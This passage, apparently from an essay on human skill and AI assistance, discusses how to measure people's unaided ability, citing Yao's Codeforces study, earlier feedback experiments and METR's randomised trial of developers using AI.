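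Most of the earlier feedback experiments have the same limitation. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer gave their students further feedback but did not then ask how well they thought they would do without the alarm system.

Organisations can measure unaided ability by testing people without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI but have learned different amounts. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and linked some of them to competitions that ban AI. Among users with no link to those competitions, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved slightly more slowly. Among users who had qualified for the competitions, there was no clear difference in improvement.

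Yao could not observe AI use directly and inferred it from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt, which skilled programmers also do without AI. Yao also did not ask people to rate their own ability, so we don't know whether a test without AI would make their self-assessments more accurate.

People can track their unaided accuracy by recording their own answers before seeing the AI's. They can't measure how much time the AI saves this way, because a second attempt at the same task benefits from the first. A developer could instead copy METR's method and toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, but this takes many tasks. METR's 16 developers completed about 15 each, and even with their results combined, the slowdown from using AI could only be estimated as between 2% and 39%.
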